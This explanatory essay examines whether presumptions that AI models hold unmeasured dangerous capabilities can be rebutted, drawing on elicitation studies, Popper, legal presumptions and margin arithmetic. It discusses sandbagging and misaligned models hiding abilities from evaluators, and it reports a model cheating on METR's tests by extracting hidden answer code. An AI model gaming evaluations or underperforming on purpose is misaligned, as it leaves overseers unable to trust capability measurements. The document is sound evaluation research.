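# Can presumptions of unmeasured dangerous capabilities in AI models be rebutted?

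## Default presumptions about AI capabilities and the complaint against them

A presumption about AI capabilities is a rule for what an assessor should assume when tests have not settled whether an AI model can do something dangerous. Developers test advanced models for abilities that could enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Any such test covers only some tasks, and the people who run it have limited time and skill, so a model could always have abilities that nobody has observed. Under some proposals, assessors would presume the worst about those abilities until the developer shows otherwise. Critics object that no developer could ever do so, and that the rule would therefore block every release.

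*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two biology studies that illustrate the choice. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, help from the frontier models (the most capable models available) of mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. In a separate study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The primer treats the protocol result as evidence about writing instructions, not about producing a virus.

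Suppose an assessor has the laboratory result and must advise on releasing a model. AI made no detectable difference on the task as set, but the trial does not show whether better prompts or extra software would have helped, or how a model from 2026 would perform. It also has no bearing on tasks outside the sequence, such as designing a new genome. CSIS describes researchers who used specialised genomic models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 viable viruses. That took experts, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is poor evidence of what a general-purpose model can do for a beginner. The assessor still has to assume something about the abilities the trial did not test.

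### Evaluations, elicitation and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has an ability that could enable severe harm. The policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators define an unwanted behaviour, then try to elicit it through red-teaming (attempts to provoke the behaviour as an adversary would) and other custom-built techniques. Some evaluations measure people's performance instead of the model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simulated biological attack in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps with and without access to a model. The difference in their success rates measures the model's contribution.

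Evaluators need capability tests because a model's skills emerge in training rather than being written in one by one. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that developers could unintentionally train a model skilled in deception, cyberattack or weapons design. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes not even then.

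One reason for that remaining ignorance is that test results depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, added software or further training. A model that fails when an evaluator only asks a question may succeed when the evaluator supplies worked examples, lets it run code and gives it twenty attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what better elicitation would show. An evaluator cannot tell from a failure alone how large the gap is.

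The results affect release through capability thresholds. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, defined a threshold as a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which existing safeguards no longer suffice and the developer must upgrade them. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level needed stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls this general pattern an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development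 if necessary to ensure this.

A developer whose model falls below the thresholds can argue for release with an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one whose top claim is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to. The sketch supports this claim with a list of capability red lines and evidence that the system crosses none of them. The paper offers it as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sound. Nearly all the evidence in an inability argument consists of null results, meaning tests in which the dangerous capability did not appear. The weight of those results depends on what the assessor assumes about the elicitation gap.

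### Where default inference rules come from

A default inference rule is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to assume when the evidence on a risk is incomplete. The idea took shape in chemical regulation, in the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). A committee of the US National Research Council wrote the report after Congress asked it to examine, among other reforms, uniform guidelines for federal agencies. Scientists had tested about 7,000 of the more than five million known substances for their ability to cause cancer, and even where animal results existed, someone had to decide what they implied for people. The report's chapter on this problem, *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment*, defines an inference guideline as an explicit, predetermined choice among the options for inferring human risk from inadequate data. The "default option" is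 the one that policy selects as "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary".

The National Academies committee also noted that agencies could share a default but differ on what would rebut it, as they did for benign tumours in test animals. Both the Interagency Regulatory Liaison Group, a joint body of four federal agencies, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) counted such tumours as evidence that a chemical causes cancer. The Liaison Group would set the assumption aside given "definitive evidence" that the chemical could not cause malignant tumours, but did not specify what that evidence would be. OSHA would consider the argument only if a company had at least two well-conducted studies in each of two mammal species, or equivalent evidence from more species, with each study running for the animals' full lifetime. The company also had to make the tissue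 slides available, supply diagnoses from a qualified pathologist who had examined each slide, and show that every tumour was either of a type known not to turn malignant or still benign when observed. The committee called the Liaison Group's version more flexible because assessors could accept any convincing evidence. Under OSHA's version, a company at least knew which experiments it had to run before the agency would consider its argument.

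A default of this sort works as a presumption, an assumption that governs decisions until someone produces the evidence specified for overturning it. The rebuttal standard is the kind and amount of evidence required. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a default puts the "burden of persuasion" on whoever wants to depart from it. *Default and Inference Options*, a paper on the same tradition, proposes reserving "default option" for assumptions that rest on policy and using "inference option" for those that rest on science. A presumption about AI could be either a scientific estimate that tests usually understate what models can do or a policy decision to err on the side of caution whatever the estimate.

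### Two presumptions about AI models

Applied to AI models, the idea gives two candidate rules. Their exact wording is:

- Assume more capability than measured.
- Presume untested capabilities present.

The rule "Assume more capability than measured" applies when there is a test result. If evaluators find that a model completes a fifth of the steps in some harmful task, the assessor assumes that a determined user could get it to complete more. In the laboratory case, the assessor would assume that the model could give the participants some help, despite the null result. "Presume untested capabilities present" applies when there is no test result. Nobody asked the models in that trial to design a genome, so the assessor would presume that they could. As worded, the rules do not specify how much capability to add, which untested capabilities count, or what evidence would overturn either presumption.

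We know of no published framework or regulation that adopts either rule in these words, but one may exist, since developers and governments have issued many documents of this kind.

The closest practice found to a presumption about untested capabilities is in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. After comprehensive testing, the company had to show that a model was sufficiently far below the relevant thresholds. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", apply the stricter safeguards, and carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need the next level up. This default inference rule puts the burden of an inconclusive result on the developer, but it covers only thresholds that the company had named and tried to test for.

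Other parts of the same policy come close to assuming more capability than was measured. The test was whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", so evaluators had to allow for unsurprising ones. Six months of new elicitation methods was enough to require a new comprehensive assessment, and Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of those methods. For the thresholds on automating AI research, the policy used an easier milestone as a proxy and treated a model as below them if it could not yet do a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours.

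The company has since replaced that version. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety at each of several capability thresholds. It acknowledges that nobody can yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good assessment. The standard for a successful argument is therefore still mostly open.

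### The opposite default and the burden of proof

Under the opposite default, a model counts as safe unless testers find danger. This default can take hold without anyone adopting it, when an outside team looks for danger, reports none, and the release goes ahead. In 2023 a contributor to an online forum on AI safety objected that some people who worked on evaluations seemed to think the evaluation team had to find evidence of danger, and that a model was safe by default if the team found none. The contributor argued that developers should instead have to supply evidence of safety, and that a government or government-approved body should review it, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence from drug companies. The contributor admitted that nobody had a concrete account of what evidence would be enough. One suggestion was an understanding of a model's internal workings thorough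 enough for people to follow nearly all of its decision-making.

Readers disagreed about what this would mean in practice. One thought that requiring safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" would effectively ban AI development, since nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. Another wanted to call it a burden of evidence, and expected developers to meet it by reporting how much effort they had put into red-teaming and that they had found no problems. Another worry was that very strict rules would hold back a responsible developer and let a less responsible one reach the most powerful systems first.

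*Affirmative safety* (2024) turned the idea into a regulatory scheme. A regulator would list categories of risk and set a ceiling for each, and a developer would have to make a proactive case that its activities stay below every ceiling. The paper's illustrative ceilings include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The evidence could come from a model's outputs, internals or training process, and from the developer's own practices, such as information security. The approach comes from industries like nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. The scheme requires developers to show that risk is low, while the two presumptions concern the narrower matter of capability. A developer might concede that a model has a dangerous ability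 and argue that its safeguards keep the risk under the ceiling.

### The complaint

The complaint is strongest when a developer has done everything an assessor could reasonably ask. Suppose the developer tests whether a model can help make a pathogen, finds no evidence that it can, and asks to release it. The assessor, following the presumption, answers that better prompting might have brought the ability out. The developer then hires virologists, adds tools, trains the model further on the task and again finds no evidence. The assessor can give the same answer, because there are always untried prompts, and a model able to recognise a test might have underperformed on purpose. No finite programme of testing can rule out these possibilities. Where the presumption covers untested capabilities, the developer is in a worse position, because each new test covers only one capability and there is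 no limit to how many could be presumed.

The developer also has no agreed standard for when to stop testing. Wu (2026) writes that the field still lacks a clear theory of when a finite set of tests can justify a claim about capability.

The critic then considers a model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen, however skilled the user. Under the presumption, it gets the same verdict as a model that can. The critic argues that if the verdict is the same whatever the facts about the model, it carries no information about risk, and an assessor who makes release depend on it has banned AI models while appearing to evaluate them.

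This argument contains two claims. The first is that nothing a developer could produce in a finite time would rebut the presumption. The second is that developers therefore never get permission to release anything. The second claim depends on the first and on the premise that an assessor must refuse release for as long as the presumption stands, rather than, for example, allow it under stricter safeguards. A person could accept the first claim and still deny that the presumption stops every release. Someone else might hold that evidence could rebut the presumption in principle, but that the testing would cost so much that few developers would ever finish.

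## What it takes to refute a claim that a capability is hidden

Whether finite evidence could ever rebut the presumption depends on what it means for a model to have a capability. Suppose a model has failed in every test to break into a practice computer network, and an assessor still suspects that it can. Such an assessor usually thinks that better elicitation would succeed, that is, that some way of using the model would get it into the network. This is an existential claim, so it is true if even one such way exists, whether or not the assessor knows which.

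### Why nobody can refute an unrestricted claim

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the philosopher Karl Popper explained why observation cannot refute a claim that something exists if the claim doesn't limit where or when it might be found. In his example, a single white raven would prove the statement that there are white ravens, but no number of black ravens would contradict it, because a white one might be somewhere nobody has looked or might not have hatched yet. Popper called statements that observation can settle in only one direction "unilaterally decidable".

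An assessor who suspects a hidden capability claims that some way of using the model yields the dangerous ability. A developer who claims that no way of using it does is making a claim with the form of a law of nature. Popper, for example, restates the conservation of energy as the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, which one working machine would refute and no search could prove. Similarly, one success by a red team would refute the developer and prove the assessor right, but even a thousand failures would settle neither claim. The assessor's suspicion is meaningful, since a test could prove it, but tests can only settle the matter in its favour. How far the failures should lower the assessor's confidence is a question of probability, which the logical form of the claims leaves open.

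The comparison with ravens is inexact because Popper's category covers only statements that mention no individual thing, and a claim about "this model" mentions one. The two claims are alike in that refuting either would take an endless search, although the search through prompts is finite if their length is limited. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different prompts of exactly 100 tokens. A search through them could finish in principle but not in practice, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Once the assessor also counts added software, further training and help from human experts as ways of using the model, there is no complete list to search.

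### The argument that evaluations set no upper bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) finds a similar asymmetry in AI testing. It is by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also wrote *Declare and Justify*. When a model completes a task, that success sets a lower bound on its capability. Even a lower bound is hard to carry over to other settings. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but it might do much better against real targets, which do not come from that set.

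Their argument that tests set no upper bound has four premises, of which they leave the second mostly implicit:

1. To set an upper bound, testers need strong evidence that the model cannot do better than it did in the test.
2. A failed test is strong evidence of this only if the testers drew out the best the model could do.
3. There is no principled way to tell whether they did.
4. Further training, added software and new ways of interacting with a model can turn failure into success.

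These premises imply that a model's failure on a test does not, on its own, set an upper bound on its capability. In support of premise 4, Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which new supporting software raised one model's success rate at exploiting a type of software flaw from 5% to 71%. They also point to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from material in its prompt. A model might narrowly fail at every component of a dangerous task, leading testers to judge it safe, and then manage all of them after reading the right examples. They think this limit applies to any method that infers capability from observed behaviour, and that more thorough testing would not remove it.

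Premise 2 sets a higher standard than most release decisions need. An assessor usually has to know whether the people who will have access to a model could get it to do harm, not the best performance that anyone could get from it. Barnett and Thiergart accept this for misuse, where evaluators need only consider capabilities that humans can bring out. If the evaluators are better at bringing out capabilities than the attackers and still fail, the attackers will probably fail too. The evaluators' failure is then evidence of a limit on what those attackers can do with the model, though the model itself may be capable of more.

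Barnett and Thiergart attach demanding conditions to this concession. Evaluators must cover every threat vector, or route to harm that an attacker might use. They also need an advantage over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it on the dangerous task. The developer must then keep the model's weights secure, because an attacker who obtains them can remove the safety training or train the model on the task too. Evaluators can probably elicit more from a model than amateurs can, but they cannot check whether they have matched a state, which may have more money and expertise and keeps its abilities secret. When a model is no better than a skilled human, states may find it easier to do the work themselves, but Barnett and Thiergart expect them to invest in elicitation if the model offers something new or makes an attack much cheaper.

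In 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations missed important threat vectors or failed to bring out what models could do. Their concession therefore describes a kind of claim that testers could refute in principle, but they give no example of testers having done so.

### Bounding the claim

Popper considered an objection from physics, where theories do predict that things exist. The periodic table implied an element with atomic number 72, now called hafnium, but chemists looked for it without success until Niels Bohr used his theory to predict several of its properties. Popper concluded that the search was made possible by these further predictions, which could be tested and from which chemists knew what to look for, rather than by the bare statement that the element existed.

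An assessor can do something similar by attaching conditions to the suspicion. A bounded capability claim specifies the task, success rate, actor, resources and period it covers. The table starts with a vague claim and adds these terms.

| Version of the claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Vague: "The model has hidden hacking ability." | None. |
| With a task: "Some way of using the model would take control of the main server in this practice network." | No finite series of failures, because other ways of using the model remain. |
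| With a success rate: "Some way of using the model would take control of that server in at least one attempt in five." | None for the claim as a whole. A low success rate counts against the method that testers tried and leaves the others open. |
| With an actor and resources: "At least one in five computer science graduates without security training would take control of that server, working alone for 40 hours with $1,000 of access to the model and free public software." | A trial with a representative group of such graduates, in which far fewer than one in five succeed. |
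| With a period: "The same would be true at any time in the six months after release." | A trial of the same kind at any point in those six months, using the methods public by then, with far fewer than one in five succeeding. |

Specifying the task and the success rate makes the claim clearer, but nobody can refute it until it also specifies the actor and the resources, because until then it covers every possible method. With those added, the claim covers only the methods that such graduates would find in 40 hours, and a trial with a sample of graduates tests those methods.

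The six-month period causes a practical difficulty because an assessor who must decide before release cannot observe it. The developer could run the trial before release, using methods more advanced than those in public use, and argue that public methods will not overtake them within six months. That argument is a forecast, which someone could dispute while accepting the trial's result.

The success rate that a trial is meant to rule out should also depend on how much harm that rate would cause, even if a higher rate would be easier to test. If 10,000 people try to misuse a model and one in 1,000 succeeds, there will be about ten successful attacks. A trial that rules out a rate of one in five is almost no evidence against a rate of one in 1,000, and ruling out the lower rate would take thousands of participants.

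Even when a claim is bounded, its defender can explain away every result against it. Popper noted that defenders of a theory can add a hypothesis, adjust a definition, question the experimenter's reliability or doubt the theorist's acumen. After a null result, the assessor might object that the graduates were not really trying, or that the model was sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Popper admitted that such moves are logically permissible and sometimes justified, as when a physicist distrusts a report of occult phenomena. But he proposed that scientists should decide, as a matter of method, not to save a threatened theory this way, and should test it again if they find that someone has.

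The equivalent for AI assessments would be to agree before the trial on which faults would void the result and how to check for each. An assessor could still raise the possibility of sandbagging afterwards, but would have to propose a test for it.

### Falsifiable, testable, rebuttable and true

A critic who calls a presumption unfalsifiable may mean that it is not falsifiable in logic (no possible observation would contradict it), not testable in practice (no one has the resources to make such an observation), or not rebuttable under the rule (the rule specifies no evidence that would require the assessor to give it up). Whether the presumption is true depends only on what the model can do.

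A claim can have some of these properties and lack others. Take the claim that some prompt of exactly 100 tokens would get the model into the practice network, and assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The claim is falsifiable because the list of possible prompts is finite, but the list is too long for anyone to test every prompt. The unrestricted claim that some way of using the model would succeed is not falsifiable. A regulator could still make it rebuttable, for example by directing assessors to drop it once two independent teams have each tried for three months and failed. If the model had the ability and both teams missed it, the developer would have rebutted the presumption even though the claim behind it was true.

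The Hawaii State Legislature's *Article III. Presumptions*, part of the state's rules of evidence, defines a presumption as a rebuttable assumption of fact that the law requires once a party has established certain other facts. It treats conclusive presumptions separately, because the judge or jury must accept those "regardless of the strength of the opposing evidence".

The difference decided part of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989). California law conclusively presumed that a child born to a wife living with her husband was the husband's, unless he was impotent or sterile. Blood tests showed a 98.07% probability that another man, Michael H., was the father of one such child, and he wanted a hearing to prove it. Justice Scalia, writing for a plurality of the court, replied that Michael had misunderstood the law. Although worded as a presumption, it made biological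 fatherhood irrelevant in all but limited circumstances. The plurality saw no difference between a rule that irrebuttably presumes the husband to be the father and a rule that refuses to recognise the adulterous natural father. A hearing on the facts would therefore have been pointless, and the proper question was whether the rule suited the policy behind it.

The same law let the husband challenge the presumption by requesting blood tests within two years of the birth, and the mother could do so if the natural father had filed a sworn statement of paternity. An AI rule could also limit who is able to rebut a presumption. If a regulator accepted evidence only from a government laboratory, and the laboratory declined to test a particular model, the presumption would be conclusive for that model's developer even though the rule appeared to allow rebuttal.

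### Whether a rule for action has to be falsifiable

A defender of the presumption can object that a presumption is an instruction, which is neither true nor false and so can't be refuted as a claim can be. *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality* quotes a formula that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed in 1983: given one fact, you must proceed as if a second were true "unless or until you have (sufficient) reason to believe" that it is not. A court that presumes an accused person innocent is choosing which mistake to risk while the evidence is incomplete, not reporting a discovery about that person. On this view, an assessor who treats a model as dangerous doesn't need a falsifiable claim either.

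The objection is right about presumptions in general, and some good rules for action apply whatever the evidence shows. Shooting instructors teach students to treat every gun as loaded, even one they have just checked and found empty. Nobody complains that this rule is unfalsifiable, because students only have to point the gun somewhere else, and the rule prevents deaths when someone has checked carelessly.

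Ullmann-Margalit's formula, however, has an exception, which she called the rebuttal clause. Whether anyone can use it depends on which fact is presumed and how much reason to disbelieve that fact counts as sufficient. Suppose the presumed fact is that some way of using the model would do harm, and the assessor accepts nothing short of refutation. No evidence can then satisfy the clause. If the assessor must also refuse release while the presumption stands, the presumption has the same effect as a prohibition on releasing such a model. Similarly, the California law was in effect a rule about legal fatherhood, although it was written as a rule about evidence.

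Lawyers have also observed that a conclusive presumption and an ordinary legal rule can be the same thing. According to *Definitions of Presumptions and Inferences*, the old rule that a child under seven is conclusively presumed incapable of crime is simply part of criminal law, and calling it a presumption only confuses people. The encyclopedia entry *Irrebuttable Presumption* notes that a ban on driving under the age of sixteen could be described as a conclusive presumption that younger people are unfit to drive. That presumption is false of some fifteen-year-olds, but legislators accept the error because a fixed age is easy to apply.

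Showing that a presumption amounts to a ban does not show that the ban is wrong, and someone who thinks the possible harm is bad enough may want one. But they would have to defend it as a ban, by comparing its drawbacks with those of other policies. They also could not tell developers that better tests might change the outcome, because developers would then spend money on trials whose results could make no difference.

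The rebuttal clause also leaves a way to avoid the ban without limiting the claim, because "sufficient reason to believe" is a weaker standard than refutation. Most physicists have sufficient reason to believe there is no perpetual motion machine, although nobody has searched the universe for one. A rule could therefore keep the unrestricted claim and state what finite evidence is enough to stop acting on it. If the rule leaves that evidence unspecified, as the Liaison Group did when it asked for "definitive evidence" about benign tumours, nobody can tell in advance whether the ban can be avoided.

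### What a bounded claim leaves out

Refuting a bounded claim is useful only if the danger falls within its bounds. Suppose the graduates all fail, the assessor approves the release, and eight months later someone publishes a technique that lets ordinary users break into real networks with the same model. The claim about the first six months was false, and the trial was good evidence against it, but the model was still dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart warn that even a small breakthrough in elicitation could improve many abilities at once, so the change might come with little notice.

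If the developer runs the model on its own servers, a rebuttal can expire after the six months. The assessor then restores the presumption, and the developer either repeats the trial with current methods or withdraws the model. This is not possible once the developer has published the weights, because people can keep copies and improve their methods for years. A claim about an open-weight model would therefore have to cover every method anyone will ever devise, and no present trial can refute such a claim.

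An unforeseen attacker causes a similar problem. The trial with graduates shows little about what a professional criminal group could do, and nothing about what an intelligence agency could do with stolen weights. The assessor can write a separate claim for each kind of attacker and ask the developer to rebut them all. This works for attackers whose skills evaluators can match or exceed. If the attacker is a state with secret abilities, evaluators cannot know whether their trial tested the claim fairly.

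Some gaps in the list of tasks are harder to fill, because nobody can write a bounded claim about a harm that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that human experts would miss. An assessor could respond by claiming that the model has some dangerous ability outside the list, but that claim is again too vague for any trial to refute.

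The actor might also be the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could be better at using its own abilities than any evaluator is at bringing them out. It might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Developers can try to defeat sandbagging by training the model directly on the task, but only where people can supply examples. That may be feasible for known security flaws, but not for a type of flaw that no human has discovered. A trial with graduates works because the developer can recruit a sample of the people the claim is about. When the claim is about what a system would do on its own initiative, the developer can test only that system, which may behave differently if it recognises the test.

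## Presuming more than was measured, and presuming what was never tested

The dispute over the rule "Assume more capability than measured" is about how much to add to a test score. Adding points doesn't help with "Presume untested capabilities present", where the dispute is about which abilities to presume.

### How large elicitation gaps have been

How much to add depends on the elicitation gap. Researchers estimate it by testing the same model with different methods and comparing the scores.

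The rise from 5% to 71% that Barnett and Thiergart cite comes from Project Naptime. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, ran GPT-4 Turbo on tests from Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark that involve exploiting buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of a block of memory. In Meta's version, the model read the program's source code and had to reply with a single input, without writing out its reasoning. Its average score was 0.05 out of 1. When Glazunov and Brand let it reason, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger, it scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. These are average scores, not success rates, because the tests gave partial credit. When Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's version, every answer that scored above zero was a partial solution.

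Naptime helped much less when the task was to crash a program. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy solution and made crashes easier to detect, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 with Meta's prompt and 0.32 with Naptime on one attempt. The same model with the same tools therefore gained 66 points on one kind of task and 6 on another.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such gains on a common scale by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same result. Most of the techniques they reviewed were equivalent to increasing training computing power more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold, though adapting the model typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They ran no experiments of their own, had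 little confidence in any single estimate, and could not tell how large the gains would be when techniques were combined.

The gap also depends on how much work the developer has already done. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave versions of GPT-4 195 tasks. The raw model completed 5%, and the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions completed 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight actions at each step. This raised the figure to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance. METR warned that its choice of tasks might have exaggerated the differences between versions. But it had only limited access to train the model further, and more access might have produced a larger gain.

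Newer measurements vary just as widely. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how models perform when they may use more tokens on each attempt. It reported their time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' horizon on narrow hacking tasks, at 80% success, was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of a run with the larger allowance at around $10, which almost any attacker could afford. In simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, which required no special skill from the person running the model.

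More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token allowance. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), another hacking benchmark, reports diminishing returns from extra time. Success rates rose substantially when models had 60 minutes instead of 30, but the further gain at 90 minutes was smaller. Since going from 60 minutes to 90 is less than a doubling, this is compatible with AISI's finding that each doubling of the token allowance added about the same amount.

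Better supporting software sometimes makes no difference either. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) with the commercial products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their models. Neither product significantly improved the results of the two 2025 models tested. Quadrupling the token allowance for one of the models barely changed its result.

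ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a very different result for a newer model on a benchmark of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a scaffold that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the second scaffold when its reasoning setting was "none".

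The largest gaps here come from tests in which the model lacked something useful, such as room to reason, memory or enough tokens. METR's comparison suggests little of the gap may remain once models have these, at least for software tasks. But it covered only two models, and the researcher who ran it thought modest changes to the commercial products might have improved their results.

### When the measured score is itself in doubt

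Adding a margin to a score assumes that evaluators agree on the score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate and found that the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
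|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tests |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

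Neither counting cheating as success nor counting it as failure clearly measures the right thing. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have managed the task honestly if it had tried. Stealing the answer also shows some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses, which is what a hacking evaluation is meant to detect. If a regulator set a threshold of 40 hours and doubled every measured horizon as a precaution, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass with a measured horizon of 11.3 hours and fail with one of 71 hours. Regulators who add a margin therefore have to specify in advance how evaluators should score cheating.

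Statistical error adds to the problem. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An assessor who doubled the central estimate would still be well below the top of that interval. If the margin covers only the elicitation gap, the assessor should either widen it to cover statistical error or apply it to the top of the interval.

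### A fixed margin and a ratchet

Suppose that evaluators do agree on the score, and that a rule sets the capability threshold at 60 points on some test and the safety margin at 15. If the best score evaluators can get from a model is 40, the assessor presumes 55, which is under the threshold, and the developer has rebutted the presumption. If the best score is 50, the assessor presumes 65 and the presumption stands. In general, the developer succeeds when S + M < T, where S is the best score evaluators can get, M is the margin and T is the threshold. In this example, the developer succeeds with any score below 45.

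Adding a margin of 15 to the measured score has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 60 to 45. Keeping the two numbers separate is still useful, because the threshold is a judgement about what level of capability is dangerous, while the margin is an estimate of how much evaluators miss. A regulator who learns that evaluators miss more than expected can raise the margin without reopening the debate over what level is dangerous.

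A fixed margin gives little protection if the testing was poor. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5 out of 100 on Meta's version of the buffer overflow tests. Adding a margin of 15 points would have given a presumed score of 20, far below a threshold of 60, but the model scored 71 with better tools. A developer could also get a low score by not trying very hard. The rule therefore has to specify how much effort goes into elicitation before the assessor adds the margin.

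If the rule sets no fixed margin, the assessor might always presume "more than whatever was found". When a model scores 40, the assessor says that better elicitation might add 20 points. The developer improves the model's tools, retests it and gets 42, and the assessor says that still better elicitation might add 18. If another model scores 10, the assessor can say that the gap might be 50. The assessor always makes the margin large enough to reach the threshold, so S + M is never below T, and even a model that scores zero fails. The critics' complaint is right about this kind of presumption.

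Some prompt would probably get slightly more out of any model than its evaluators did, which makes the ratchet tempting. But if a model scored 40, "more than 40" is true even if the model could only reach 41, and that is no reason to treat it as if it had reached 60. The assessor must also claim how much more the model could do, and that claim can be wrong.

Some statements by evaluators and developers do not specify this amount. Barnett and Thiergart write that protective measures must go beyond the capabilities demonstrated in a test, but that "we cannot be certain how far beyond". OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Both statements are compatible with a fixed margin, but because neither provides one, an assessor who relied on them alone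 would be free to use the ratchet.

An assessor can also raise the presumed score for a good reason. If new tools raise the measured score from 40 to 47, the presumed score rises from 55 to 62, and a rebuttal that had succeeded now fails. The margin is still 15, and the verdict changed because the measured score rose. The assessor would not have a good reason if they added 15 to 40, treated the resulting 55 as a new finding and added 15 again.

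### Setting the margin from past gaps

An assessor could base the margin on a record of what evaluators have missed before. For each of several older models, the assessor would subtract the best score at release from the best score anyone has since obtained from it on the same test. Suppose there are 19 such gaps and the new model's gap is no more likely than any other to be the largest of the 20. The chance that it exceeds all the earlier ones is then one in twenty, so a margin equal to the largest past gap would be enough with 95% probability.

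*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show how the margin should depend on the quality of the tests. It places all dangers on a single scale and treats the highest level that any test detects as an estimate of the true level. That estimate is biased downwards, because tests can miss a danger that is present but are assumed never to report one that is absent. In the simplest case, the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with a detection rate of k per point, and the probability that the estimate falls at least M points short of the true level is e^(−kM).

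If k is 0.2, the average shortfall is about 5 points. A model whose true level is exactly 60 then has about a 5% chance of scoring 45 or less and so passing under the 15-point margin. If the tests are half as sensitive, the chance is about 22%. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this sensitivity accurately will usually be hard.

Both methods assume the next gap will resemble the earlier ones. Some evidence suggests it will be larger. AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from a bigger token allowance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, likewise found that a fixed allowance can understate capability more as models advance. The next model's gap could therefore exceed the largest of 19 earlier ones.

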